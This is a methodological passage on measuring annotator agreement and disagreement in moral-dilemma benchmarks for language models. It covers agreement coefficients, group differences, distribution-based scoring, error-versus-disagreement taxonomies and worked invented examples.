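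As in the experiment on hate speech, this figure can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Two people who each say "unacceptable" 90% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of items. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two answers to the same item would differ if all the answers were shuffled randomly among the items. A negative alpha means agreement is worse than chance. The table gives alpha for two annotators who disagree on 20 of 200 items.

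| | Answers split evenly | Answers split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 90 items | 10 items |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 90 items | 170 items |
| They disagree | 20 items | 20 items |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected disagreement | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Alpha | 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44 |

The lower alpha reflects a real weakness. In the right-hand column, the two annotators made 40 "acceptable" judgments in total, and the other annotator agreed with only 20 of them. In the left-hand column, the other annotator agreed with 180 of the 200 "acceptable" judgments. The second benchmark's few "acceptable" keys are therefore much less trustworthy than its 90% agreement suggests.

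Such coefficients become erratic when answers are very lopsided. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports 78.6% exact agreement on one rating scale but a Cohen's kappa (a close relative of alpha for two judges) of −0.11. A few answers can produce this result. Two judges rating 14 summaries would get the same figures if one gave the lower mark twice, the other gave it once, and they never gave it to the same summary.

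Statisticians have proposed alternatives that are less affected by common answers. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes several, including Bennett's S, which assumes that all answers are equally likely, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the right-hand column, S is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88, while alpha is 0.44. Because the coefficients can differ this much, authors should register their choice and publish percentage agreement with it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside a coefficient for model judges, because raw agreement helps to distinguish inconsistent judging from an effect of skewed labels.

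Alpha is also limited for contested dilemmas because it measures how well one person's answers tell the items apart, not how stable the population's opinion is. Suppose that 70% of the population would say "unacceptable" in every one of the 200 dilemmas. Observed and expected disagreement are then both 42%, so alpha is 0, even though each dilemma has a clear majority that a new sample would reproduce.

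The label distribution, which is the share of annotators who gave each answer, describes opinion more directly. For Dana's case it is 70% "unacceptable" and 30% "acceptable". It needs an interval, since a 7–3 split is compatible with about 40% to 89% of the population saying "unacceptable", while 70 out of 100 narrows the range to about 60% to 78%. Readers can work out the majority label from the distribution, but not the reverse.

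### Agreement about what is right and about who benefits

Low agreement sometimes means that annotators were careless. One way to check is to ask them a less contentious question about the same cases. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) collected such data in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, while testing whether models treat people less fairly when they must infer someone's gender and race from a puzzle. Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and chose the action they thought was right, first from the story alone and then after reading the consequences of each option. They also said which option was better for one particular person in the story, regardless of whether it was moral.

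In one dilemma, a teacher knows that a colleague and close friend is bullying students. Silence would benefit the friend, but a majority of the annotators favoured reporting the bullying. The table shows the annotators' agreement over all 100 dilemmas. The last column follows from the first, because two of the three pairs of annotators disagree whenever the vote is two to one.

| Question | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Two-to-one votes |
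|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, from the story alone | 66% | 0.32 | about 51 |
| Right action, after reading consequences | 68% | 0.36 | about 48 |
| Which option benefits the person | 96% | 0.92 | about 6 |

The annotators most likely disagreed about what was right, although the stories might also omit facts that matter to the verdict but not to who benefits. They evidently read the stories, since they agreed 96% of the time about who benefits. Skewed answers don't explain the difference in agreement between questions, because the figures imply chance agreement of about 50% on all three.

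About half of the "right action" labels depend on a single vote, so Shafiei and colleagues sensibly based their fairness measure on the benefit answers instead. They also found that models agreed with the majority's moral verdicts between 62% and 88% of the time. The average annotator agreed with those verdicts about 83% of the time, including cases where that annotator's own vote decided the majority. A model that scores 80% is therefore hard to distinguish from another annotator.

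They call a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36 "moderate", but it would be only "fair" on the best-known scale for such values, from 1977. James notes that researchers do not universally accept these thresholds, and the number is more useful than the label. Even when kappa is low for single annotators, the average of several annotators can still be reliable. If one annotator's reliability is 0.32, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.59 for the average of three similar annotators and 0.90 for the average of 20.

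### Two items with the same split

The label distribution shows how many people disagree, but not whether the disagreement is between groups. Two more invented dilemmas illustrate this. In one, Sam skips a cousin's wedding to run a marathon. In the other, Priya moves her father into a care home against his wishes. The annotators are split evenly between groups A and B, which could be two generations or two religious communities.

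| | Sam | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Group A accepts the act | 50% | 90% |
| Group B accepts the act | 50% | 10% |
| Everyone together accepts it | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement within each group | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| Agreement between the groups | 50% | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Overall agreement | 50% | 50% |

In a large pool, half of all pairs come from the same group and half from different groups, so overall agreement on Priya's case is 50% (the average of 82% and 18%), the same as on Sam's. Reporting only the overall figures would make both dilemmas look evenly contested, yet most people in either group would find Priya's case easy.

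The difference also affects how to judge a model. A model that calls each act acceptable half the time reproduces the overall distribution in both cases, but in Priya's case it is 40 percentage points away from both group A and group B, so it represents neither.

### Separating group differences from individual ones

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into a general method. Its group association index divides how much a group's members agree among themselves by how much they agree with everyone else. A value near 1 means that membership makes little difference, and a higher value means that members agree more with each other than with everyone else. With the percentages above, the index is 1 for Sam and 82/18, or about 4.6, for Priya. In practice, researchers calculate it over many items and can use alpha and a matching cross-group coefficient instead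 of percentages.

Chance can also produce a high index, so Prabhakaran and colleagues add a permutation test. They shuffle the group labels among raters and recalculate the index, keeping each rater's ratings together so that a few harsh raters aren't treated as many. After many shuffles, they count how often the random groups produced a more extreme value than the real ones. They also correct for the number of tests, since testing 20 groups at the 5% level produces one false difference on average.

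Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to the D3CODE ratings and to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people had rated for safety. They cite earlier research in which race and gender made little difference to safety ratings separately but mattered in combination.

Ratios become misleading when agreement is low, as it often is for moral dilemmas. If alpha is 0.06 within a group and its cross-group counterpart is 0.02, the index is 3. If the two values are 0.46 and 0.42, the index is about 1.1, although the gap is 0.04 both times. Authors should publish both values next to the index. They should also not treat a group result as a fact about individuals, a mistake Xu and Jurgens warn against, since even in Priya's case one person in ten sides with the other group.

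Averaging over items before comparing groups can hide real differences. Suppose that in a second dilemma group A accepts the act 10% of the time and group B 90%, the reverse of Priya's case. Averaged over both dilemmas, each group's acceptance rate is 50%. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) describe this problem in *Are we chasing ghosts?* and recommend measuring each item separately before averaging the results.

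Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos base their measure on polarization, the extent to which ratings form more than one peak. If 40% of people choose each end of a five-point scale, 10% choose each neighbouring point and nobody chooses the middle, the second peak is 30 percentage points higher than its neighbour. Dividing this by the height of the main peak gives 30/40, or 0.75. They then test whether the members of a real group are less polarized among themselves than random groups of the same size. In four datasets about toxic, hateful or unsafe language, they found effects of gender and ethnicity. However, their formula and their explanation give opposite signs, so readers should check the code before relying on the direction of any group's result.

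The measure would be useless for the invented benchmark, because a chart with only two bars, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", can never have two peaks. Using it would require a graded scale. Comparing acceptance rates would be a simpler alternative.

### How many annotators each item needs

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that 20 annotators per item are enough to attribute polarization to groups reliably. Beyond 20, extra annotators improved the estimates only slightly, and some variation remained however many they added. Their evidence on larger numbers comes from two related sets of chatbot conversations, most of which did not polarize annotators, so moral dilemmas might need more than 20.

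Their figure also applies to patterns over a whole dataset. Finding a group difference on a single dilemma takes far more annotators unless the gap is very large. The next table gives the approximate number of annotators needed per group to detect a difference 80% of the time, using a conventional significance test at the 5% level.

| Acceptance in the two groups | Annotators needed in each group |
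|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7 |
| 70% and 30% | 25 |
| 60% and 40% | 100 |

With 20 annotators per dilemma, ten from each group, the invented study would detect the split over Priya's father but miss most smaller ones. Testing all 200 dilemmas would also produce about ten false alarms. The researchers could preregister a few dilemmas to test individually, assign more annotators to those, and report only average group differences for the rest.

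Studies that treat every rating as independent tend to underestimate how many raters they need. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best number of raters per item to make significance tests reliable. That number rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot-safety dataset when the calculation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset when separate sets of raters handled separate batches of items. The use of separate sets of raters resembles the invented plan, in which each person judges only ten dilemmas.

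### Scoring a model against a distribution

Researchers compare a model with a distribution of human answers by asking the model the same question many times. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of "acceptable" and the model says "acceptable" in 95 of 100 runs, the distance is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. The same model would score 95 out of 100 if only the majority answer counted as correct.

When there are more than two answers, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Suppose that 55% of people say "acceptable", 35% "unacceptable" and 10% "unclear", while the model's shares are 90%, 10% and 0%. The distance is (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.10)/2, which is again 0.35.

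Even a model with exactly the right distribution would not score 0, because of sampling error. Twenty people drawn from a population that divides 60 to 40 will often split 11–9 or 14–6, so the model would be about 0.09 away from the sample on average. Papers should report this expected distance so that readers do not mistake sampling error for misalignment.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used the same distance. Its 1,618 dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them so that models would be less likely to recognize the forum or side with the narrator. They kept the 7.2% of rewrites that GPT-4o-mini never flagged as resembling forum posts. Forum users had given 51,776 verdicts on these dilemmas, or 32 per dilemma. Ten models, all since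 superseded, then answered each dilemma as many times as people had.

The GPT models were closest to people, with an average distance of about 0.25. The researchers calculated an average of about 0.28 for Claude models, and a "council" that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model reached 0.22. Where people were most divided, the distance rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council.

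Two trivial programs help to interpret these numbers, one that chooses every answer by coin toss and one that always gives the majority's verdict. The dilemmas are spread evenly over five bands of consensus, and the table uses the midpoint of each band and ignores sampling error.

| Share of people in the majority | Distance of the coin | Distance of the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
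| 60–70% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 90–100% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both programs average 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The overall average therefore can't distinguish a program with no information about the dilemmas from one with the majority's view of each. Only the breakdown by consensus can, and it shows that the models behave more like the second program. Any model that gives firm, conventional answers will be further from people's answers on dilemmas where people are more divided, even if its moral judgment there is no worse. The study shows that models are too decisive about contested cases.

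Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. When the researchers instructed the models to weigh values in proportion to how often people mention them on a given topic, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08. On 300 new dilemmas it fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Coin flips could not produce averages this low, because they do badly wherever people agree. In the most divided band, however, the reported distance of 0.05 is no better than that of coin flips. It is also surprisingly low, since chance variation alone should produce about 0.07 with about 32 independent answers per dilemma.

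The human side of the comparison also has weaknesses. The forum's users could read one another's comments, and they judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten versions. In a check of the rewriting, 100 people mostly gave the same answers about the narrator, the issue and the disputed action whichever version they read, but nobody collected human moral verdicts on the rewritten versions.

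### When to match the distribution

A model should match the human distribution if it is claimed to represent a population, for example when a company wants to use it to predict how customers will react to a policy. If the population contains groups like those in Priya's case, the model should match each group's distribution when someone asks about that group.

Matching the distribution of human answers is the wrong aim for a model that gives advice. Suppose that 60% of people would accept what a user plans to do. A model that tells 60 of every 100 such users to go ahead, and warns the other 40 that it would be wrong, has a distance of 0 from the human answers, but it gives people in the same situation opposite advice at random. A better reply would explain that people disagree and why. Researchers can also score how well a model knows the extent of disagreement, by asking it what percentage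 of Canadian adults would accept the act and comparing its estimate with the survey.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested replies that merged several perspectives. One hundred participants rated these replies as reflecting more viewpoints than ordinary ones (4.46 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale). They preferred the merged replies overall in 51.6% of comparisons, which the paper reports as significant (p = 0.032). But with five comparisons per participant, a simple test of that percentage gives a p-value of about 0.47, so the participants may have had no preference.

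Matching the split in annotators' judgments does not show that a model's judgments are morally right, since a large share of the population may be wrong. When the split exists because some annotators misread the case, a model that matches it reproduces their mistake.

### Estimating a single hidden answer

Some researchers make the opposite assumption, that every item has one correct answer and annotators perceive it imperfectly. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) analyzed more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, Reddit comments and news under this assumption. Annotators had marked whether each text expressed values such as care, fairness or loyalty. The paper used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates the correct answers and each annotator's error rates together.

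An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that 20% of texts express care, and that each annotator notices half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Two annotators say that a text does not express care and a third says that it does. The method multiplies the probabilities under each possible answer:

- If the text expresses care: 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0250.
- If it does not: 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0361.

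The probability that the text expresses care is 0.0250/(0.0250 + 0.0361), or 41%. A majority vote would have labeled the text as not expressing care. Since these annotators often miss care but rarely report it when it is absent, a single "yes" is strong evidence of it.

Compared with the estimated answers, people missed 52.7% of moral content on average, and three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) missed 19.4%. The models had a somewhat higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that the models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators, although they ranked in the middle or lower at judging whether a tweet or Reddit comment had any moral content.

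The ranking is less reliable than it sounds because Skorski and Landowska added each model to the calculation as one more annotator, so its own answers helped determine the ground truth it was scored against. This matters most for the news texts, which have only about 1.3 human annotations each. The Reddit comments had six human coders, so a model's rank there is its place among seven. An expert reviewed some texts in which the models had found more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases, but one expert's judgment is limited evidence that hundreds of people missed moral content.

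The method, like others in its family, also assumes that disagreement comes from unreliable annotators and never from real ambiguity in the item, as Xu and Jurgens explain. The 41% in the example is the probability that a single hidden answer is "yes", not the share of people who would see care in the text. This assumption is defensible when trained annotators apply a coding guide to tweets, but in Dana's case it would count three dissenting opinions as errors. Xu and Jurgens describe a compromise called NUTMEG, which estimates a separate answer for each demographic group but still treats disagreement within a group as noise.

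### What to publish

Whichever method the authors prefer, others can try a different one only if they have the data. Researchers often release a single label per item or leave out annotators' backgrounds, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out. The authors of the invented benchmark should publish the following:

- The individual ratings, with one row per judgment and a random code for each annotator. Anyone can then calculate another coefficient or look for unusually harsh raters. The file should include the ratings of excluded people, with the reason for exclusion.
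- The label distribution for each item, with the number of annotators and an interval. For the benchmark as a whole, they should give percentage agreement, alpha with its interval, and how common each answer was.
- Results for each group, before and after population weighting, with intervals. If 18 of 20 people in a group accept an act, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Where a group is too small for a useful estimate, the authors should say so and not leave it out of the table.
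- The annotators' rationales, with names and identifying details removed, so that later researchers can classify the reasons in another way.
- A list of unresolved items. A 12–8 vote is compatible with anything from about 39% to 78% of the population choosing the more popular answer, so it does not establish a majority. The authors should report models' scores with and without these items.
- What they withheld to protect privacy, and why. Someone who knows a colleague's age, province and religion might find that person's row and read ten of their moral judgments. The authors can use broad age bands, merge groups with fewer than ten members in the public file, and let researchers apply for access to the detailed version. They need to explain these limits to annotators before asking for consent, because nobody can recall a file once others have downloaded it.

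## Telling errors from moral disagreement

Suppose 20 annotators split 12–8 on a dilemma. The case may leave out a fact that matters, some annotators may have misread it, or everyone may have understood it and still disagreed. The agreement statistics are the same in all three situations, but the remedies differ. Rewriting a case until a real disagreement disappears removes what the benchmark was meant to measure. But if benchmark authors keep a confusing case and label it "contested", they will mark models down for failing to match a split caused by bad wording.

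### Published schemes for the causes

Xu and Jurgens summarize three of the schemes researchers have proposed for sorting these causes. Basile and colleagues (2021) listed differences between individuals, features of the material, and inconsistency that depends on context. Sandri and colleagues (2023) separated sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. Uma and colleagues (2021) based their scheme on six datasets, most with objective tasks such as labeling parts of speech, and left subjectivity out. All three schemes explain why annotators differ from one another, so none of them covers a wrong answer key or a faulty scorer.

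The causes also interact. Xu and Jurgens point out that a text can be clear for one question and ambiguous for another. Nearly everyone could say whether Dana told the manager something false, but people asked whether Dana acted acceptably have to decide for themselves whether Lee's reasons count.

Some studies treat any disagreement between annotators as a sign of subjectivity. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained programs to predict which arguments people will connect with different values. They counted an argument as subjective whenever at least one annotator differed from the rest. Some of these differences are reasonable. Given the argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas, one annotator might connect it with universalism and another with achievement and personal security, and both readings are defensible. But the definition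 also counts mistakes as subjectivity. If four annotators share a view and each slips 5% of the time, about 19% of arguments will look subjective. Methods that estimate a single hidden answer make the opposite error by treating every difference as a slip.

Examining the disagreements themselves is better. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* for online comments in six languages, which native speakers had judged alongside the surrounding conversation. They concluded that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible interpretations rather than noise.

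### Asking annotators to explain and recheck

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed method for separating error from legitimate variation. Four annotators labeled 500 natural language inference items, deciding whether a statement was true, false or undetermined given a short text. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation.

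In one item, the text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement as true, but all four annotators later rejected the explanation for that label. Another marked it as false because the text says cents, not dollars. Two of the other three annotators thought this reasoning made sense, but the annotator who gave it later rejected it, so the label counts as an error.

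By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second increase is less informative, because that filter removes unpopular labels by design. Many items still had more than one valid label after either filter.

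Other annotators' judgments were a poor predictor of which labels an annotator would take back. Of the 100 labels with the least support from other annotators, the annotators who gave them later judged only 47 to be errors. If this also holds for moral dilemmas, researchers should hesitate to call an answer a mistake without asking the person who gave it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data to estimate how much of the variation came from difficult items, from stable habits of individual annotators, and from momentary lapses. They found all three, and the differences in habits were large. By their estimates, a typical judge accepted about 90% of explanations, but a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%, and one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. People also differed in how often they rejected their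 own work, from about 2% to 21% over the same range. The error count therefore depends partly on how self-critical the annotators are, though these estimates come from only four people.

Chew and colleagues also found that the odds of an annotator departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. This fits the idea that people can hold a minority reading for good reasons. However, Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify the ambiguous items, so both results may partly follow from how they defined ambiguity. They also caution that a stable pattern of disagreement does not prove that there are several legitimate views, since two annotators may consistently agree because they share a bad habit or had the same training.

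Rechecking takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had four language models write and check the explanations instead. The models justified almost every possible label, averaging between 2.87 and 3 per item, while people had explained 1.76. They also rated an explanation as more valid when it appeared alone than when it appeared beside the alternatives. Checking brought most models' answers closer to the spread of opinion among 100 human annotators, and removing the errors the models flagged improved a program trained on the data more than removing the errors people had flagged. These results show that the checks are useful for training, but not that the models found the labels people would recognize as their own mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models used as annotators can also hide human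 disagreement on contested subjects.

Researchers would need to change one part of the VariErr method for a moral benchmark. Annotators saw each other's explanations during the recheck, so someone who dropped a label may have noticed a mistake or found a colleague's argument convincing. On a moral question, being convinced is a change of mind, not an error. Researchers could first show each annotator only the case and their own answer, and ask whether they had misread anything. They could then show the other explanations and record any change separately.

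### Comparing the evidence people used

Researchers can also ask annotators to mark the words that decided their answer. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used a dataset in which three people labeled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that supported their label. On posts where annotators disagreed only about hateful versus offensive, 58.2% of the pairs with different labels had both highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted. Average overlap was about the same whether two people chose different labels (0.586) or the same one (0.568). Muhumuza and colleagues infer that most of these annotators read the same content but drew the line between offense and hatred in different places.

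When annotators highlight the same words, that is good evidence against carelessness. It is weaker evidence against misreading, because someone who doesn't notice that a writer quotes a slur to condemn it will highlight the same slur as everyone else. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a 2–1 split could still come from one person's misreading. Annotators should therefore also explain what they took the highlighted words to mean.

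Muhumuza and colleagues propose a five-point scale of harm and predict that it would reduce disagreement at the boundary. But Xu and Jurgens cite research in which finer scales increased variability, so authors should test such a scale before adopting it.

### A taxonomy for moral benchmarks

The taxonomy below combines the published schemes with the faults that researchers have found in answer keys, rubrics and scorers. The combined taxonomy has not yet been tested. All the examples are invented. In one, an elderly neighbor tells Omar in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart tablets, and Omar tells her daughter.

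| Cause and definition | Example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or underspecified case: the text permits several readings or omits a decisive fact | The case does not say whether Omar's neighbor understands the risk | Ask people to retell the case, then add the fact in different versions | Rewrite and collect new ratings |
| Factual dispute: people read the case alike but hold different beliefs about the world | A father gives a baby honey, and annotators disagree about whether that is dangerous | Ask the factual question separately and see whether the answers predict the verdicts | State the fact in the case after an expert has checked it |
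| Mismatch between item and concept: the case measures something other than intended | A "fairness" item about splitting a bill turns on etiquette | Ask people who have not seen the label what the case is about | Reclassify or replace the item |
| Wrong or one-sided key: the key does not give the answer or distribution that the claim requires | The key says "acceptable", but 85 of 100 new annotators say "unacceptable" | Collect fresh judgments from people who cannot see the key | Correct the key or use a distribution |
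| Rubric defect: a criterion is irrelevant, missing or too narrow | Full marks for Dana's case require a mention of company policy | Count how many good answers meet the criterion | Rewrite the criterion and rescore |
| Careless or misread annotation: an answer does not express the person's view of the case | Someone thinks that Lee, not Dana, spoke to the manager | Ask the annotator to recheck, and compare the stated reason with the text | Void the judgment and keep the item |
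| Translation or cultural mismatch: the wording or setting means different things to different readers | In French, Dana's lie sounds like a polite refusal to answer | Compare retellings across languages and consult local readers | Retranslate, adapt or narrow the claim |
| Scorer error: the automated scorer misapplies a sound key or rubric | A program finds the word "unacceptable" in "I would not call this unacceptable" | Have people mark the same answers | Fix the scorer and rescore |
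| Remaining moral disagreement: people who understand the case and accept the same facts still judge it differently | Some put the neighbor's wishes first, others her safety | Rule out the other causes and check that both sides stand by their answers | Keep the item as contested |

Rubric defects and scorer errors make the score differ from what people think of the answer, but they do not make annotators disagree about a verdict. Researchers will therefore miss them if they look only at items with low agreement.

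Annotators can also agree perfectly on items that do not match the concept a benchmark is meant to test. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues used *BenchBrowser* (2026), a search tool that retrieves test items relevant to a described use, to find such mismatches in general benchmarks. The "Hindu Knowledge" benchmark, for example, tests the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of spiritual texts. In a moral benchmark, the 15 pairs that Liga and colleagues rejected show a related problem, since annotators often found a second standard as relevant as the intended one.

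The last category is the hardest to establish because it depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for the others. Almost every short dilemma leaves out some facts, so a critic could call almost any of them underspecified. A missing fact should count as the cause of a disagreement only if adding it changes people's verdicts.

### One dilemma from start to finish

The invented benchmark failed its gate because only 171 of the 200 keys matched. One of the 29 mismatches is Omar's case, where the key is "unacceptable" but 11 of the 20 annotators answered "acceptable". The registered plan allows the authors to repair the benchmark and test it once more, so they have to find out what went wrong.

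The researchers mix the 29 mismatched items with 29 randomly chosen items whose keys matched. For each item, they recruit 20 new people to give a verdict and a one-sentence reason for it. Two coders from outside the team then assign a cause to any disagreement they find, without seeing the keys, the annotators' backgrounds or each other's codes, and without knowing which items were mismatched.

On Omar's case, 12 of the new annotators answer "acceptable" and eight "unacceptable". One coder calls this a moral disagreement about privacy. The other notices from the annotators' reasons that nine of the 12 assumed the neighbor was confused, while five of the eight assumed she had made a considered decision. Fourteen of the 20 had therefore added a fact that is not in the case, and another had misread the story and thought that Omar told the whole street. Under the taxonomy, coders can use the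 label "moral disagreement" only after the missing fact has been tested, so the authors write two versions of the case. In one, the neighbor has become forgetful and cannot explain what the tablets are for. In the other, her doctor has explained the risk and she understands it.

One hundred new people judge each version. When the neighbor is confused, 92 accept what Omar did. When she understands the risk, 54 accept it and 46 do not. In this second group, 95 can retell the facts correctly and only four call the case unclear. Whether the neighbor understands the risk clearly matters to people's judgments, but they still disagree when told that she does.

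The authors wrote this item to set respect for a confidence against protection from harm, and most of that conflict disappears if the neighbor cannot decide for herself. They therefore choose the version in which she understands the risk, even though the other version had 92% agreement. In a second group of 100, recruited some weeks later, 58% accept Omar's act, close enough to the first group's 54% to satisfy the rule for contested items. The authors keep the item as contested and use the distribution of answers as its key. Since 54 out of 100 doesn't establish a majority, they leave the item out of any score that claims to measure agreement with most Canadians. If both versions had remained unclear to readers, they would have dropped the item.

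The final split is almost the same as the original 11–9, but it now comes from people judging the same act.

Coding the 29 matching items keeps the authors from repeating a mistake described earlier, in which researchers looked for bad wording only among the failures. If the coders find a missing fact in 12 of the 29 mismatches and 10 of the 29 matches, missing facts are common throughout the benchmark and explain few of the mismatches. In that case, the authors should review all 200 items before the second gate. The authors should also report how often the two coders initially agreed, because a taxonomy that coders cannot apply consistently is unreliable.

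### The repairs to MORABLES

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of repair. The benchmark contains 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, and asks models to choose the moral of each from five options. In one fable, a crane removes a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay her on the grounds that he did not bite off her head. The correct moral is that one should expect no reward for serving the wicked. The four wrong options, or distractors, should be plausible but not fit the story. Two come from other fables, one with details added to make it more tempting. A language model wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits and one from only the story's opening.

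Five graduate-level native English speakers reviewed the options after a trial on 20 fables, in which their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.75). Two of them independently answered each question and could select more than one option if several seemed equally valid. When both answered incorrectly, Marcuzzo and colleagues reviewed the fable and wrote new options where necessary. 152 fables, or 21%, needed at least one new moral or distractor.

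Such a high figure after automated similarity checks strongly supports human review. But the review probably missed some faults. When a distractor is as good as the official moral, two readers picking between them at random will both choose the distractor only a quarter of the time. A new group of readers could have measured how many faulty items remained. The paper's main results compare 11 models, led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84.8%, but include no human score on the repaired questions.

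For the finished stories, Marcuzzo and colleagues report human results only for morals written by three models. The same five annotators rated how well these morals fitted the stories, with averages between 3.66 and 3.83 out of 5. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.35) with a measure of similarity to the official moral. A moral can evidently suit a story without resembling the official one, which makes it harder to insist on a single correct answer.

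Marcuzzo and colleagues also replaced morals that reflected outdated values. A fable's official moral may accurately record what its author taught even if modern readers reject it. Replacing it changes the question from what the author meant to what present-day readers can endorse. There are good reasons to do that, but a log of repairs should list these replacements separately from corrections of ambiguous options.

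### Minority views and the label "error"

Any error taxonomy is open to the objection that benchmark authors decide what counts as an error. They can code a reason that seems strange to them as a misreading and remove it, and people whose lives differ most from the authors' are the most likely to give such reasons. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community interpreted gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and an outsider could easily have mistaken the community members' labels for carelessness.

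The objection defeats any procedure that identifies errors by how rare an answer is. It has less force if coders mark an answer as an error only when they have evidence that does not depend on the verdict, such as a retelling that contradicts the text or the annotator's admission of a slip. Coders should check majority answers for the same evidence, since 12 people can all misread a case.

Blinding coders to the annotators' groups reduces the temptation to discount some people, although a reason that mentions scripture or a particular neighborhood may reveal who wrote it. But a coder who knows nothing about the annotator may fail to recognize a cultural reading of the case. To address this, coders can first work blind, and someone who shares the annotator's background can then review every judgment the coders propose to void. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive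 AI* (2025) goes further and asks the annotators why they disagree, which helped its researchers understand how people had interpreted the labels.

As with exclusion checks, authors should report voided judgments by group and give the results with and without them. Suppose coders void 120 of the invented benchmark's 4,000 judgments, and 36 of those 120 come from a religious minority that gave 400 judgments in total. The coders have then voided 9% of that group's judgments and 2.3% of everyone else's. The gap does not prove bias, because more of the group may have read the cases in a second language. If so, the fault lies in the wording, and the authors should rewrite the items instead of discarding the answers.

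These safeguards cannot make the coding morally neutral, because whether a missing fact seems important depends partly on one's moral views. For example, a coder who thinks that motives are irrelevant to right and wrong will not notice that a case omits them. The two coders should therefore differ in moral outlook, and the authors should test a missing fact if either coder thinks it matters.

The opposite policy of treating every split as a legitimate difference of opinion doesn't protect minorities either. If members of a minority reject Omar's act because they read a bad translation in which he told the whole street, recording their answers as the group's moral view misrepresents them.

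### Errors of the benchmark and failures of the model

Researchers also classify the mistakes models make, such as overlooking someone who would be harmed or drawing a conclusion that does not follow. The taxonomy above describes the benchmark instead, except for its last category, which describes the people. A fault in the benchmark can easily be mistaken for a fault in the model, because both appear in the data as a lost point.

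Suppose a model answers "acceptable" to Omar's original case and explains that the neighbor may not understand the danger. The answer key is "unacceptable", so the model scores zero, and a researcher who reads its explanation might record a failure to respect privacy. But nine of the 12 people who accepted the act had made the same assumption. The two rewritten versions of the case can show whether the model made an error. If it gives different reasons once the case specifies that the neighbor understands the risk, its first answer was a reasonable response to a vague question. If it still says that she may not understand, it has ignored a stated fact, which is an error whichever verdict it reaches.

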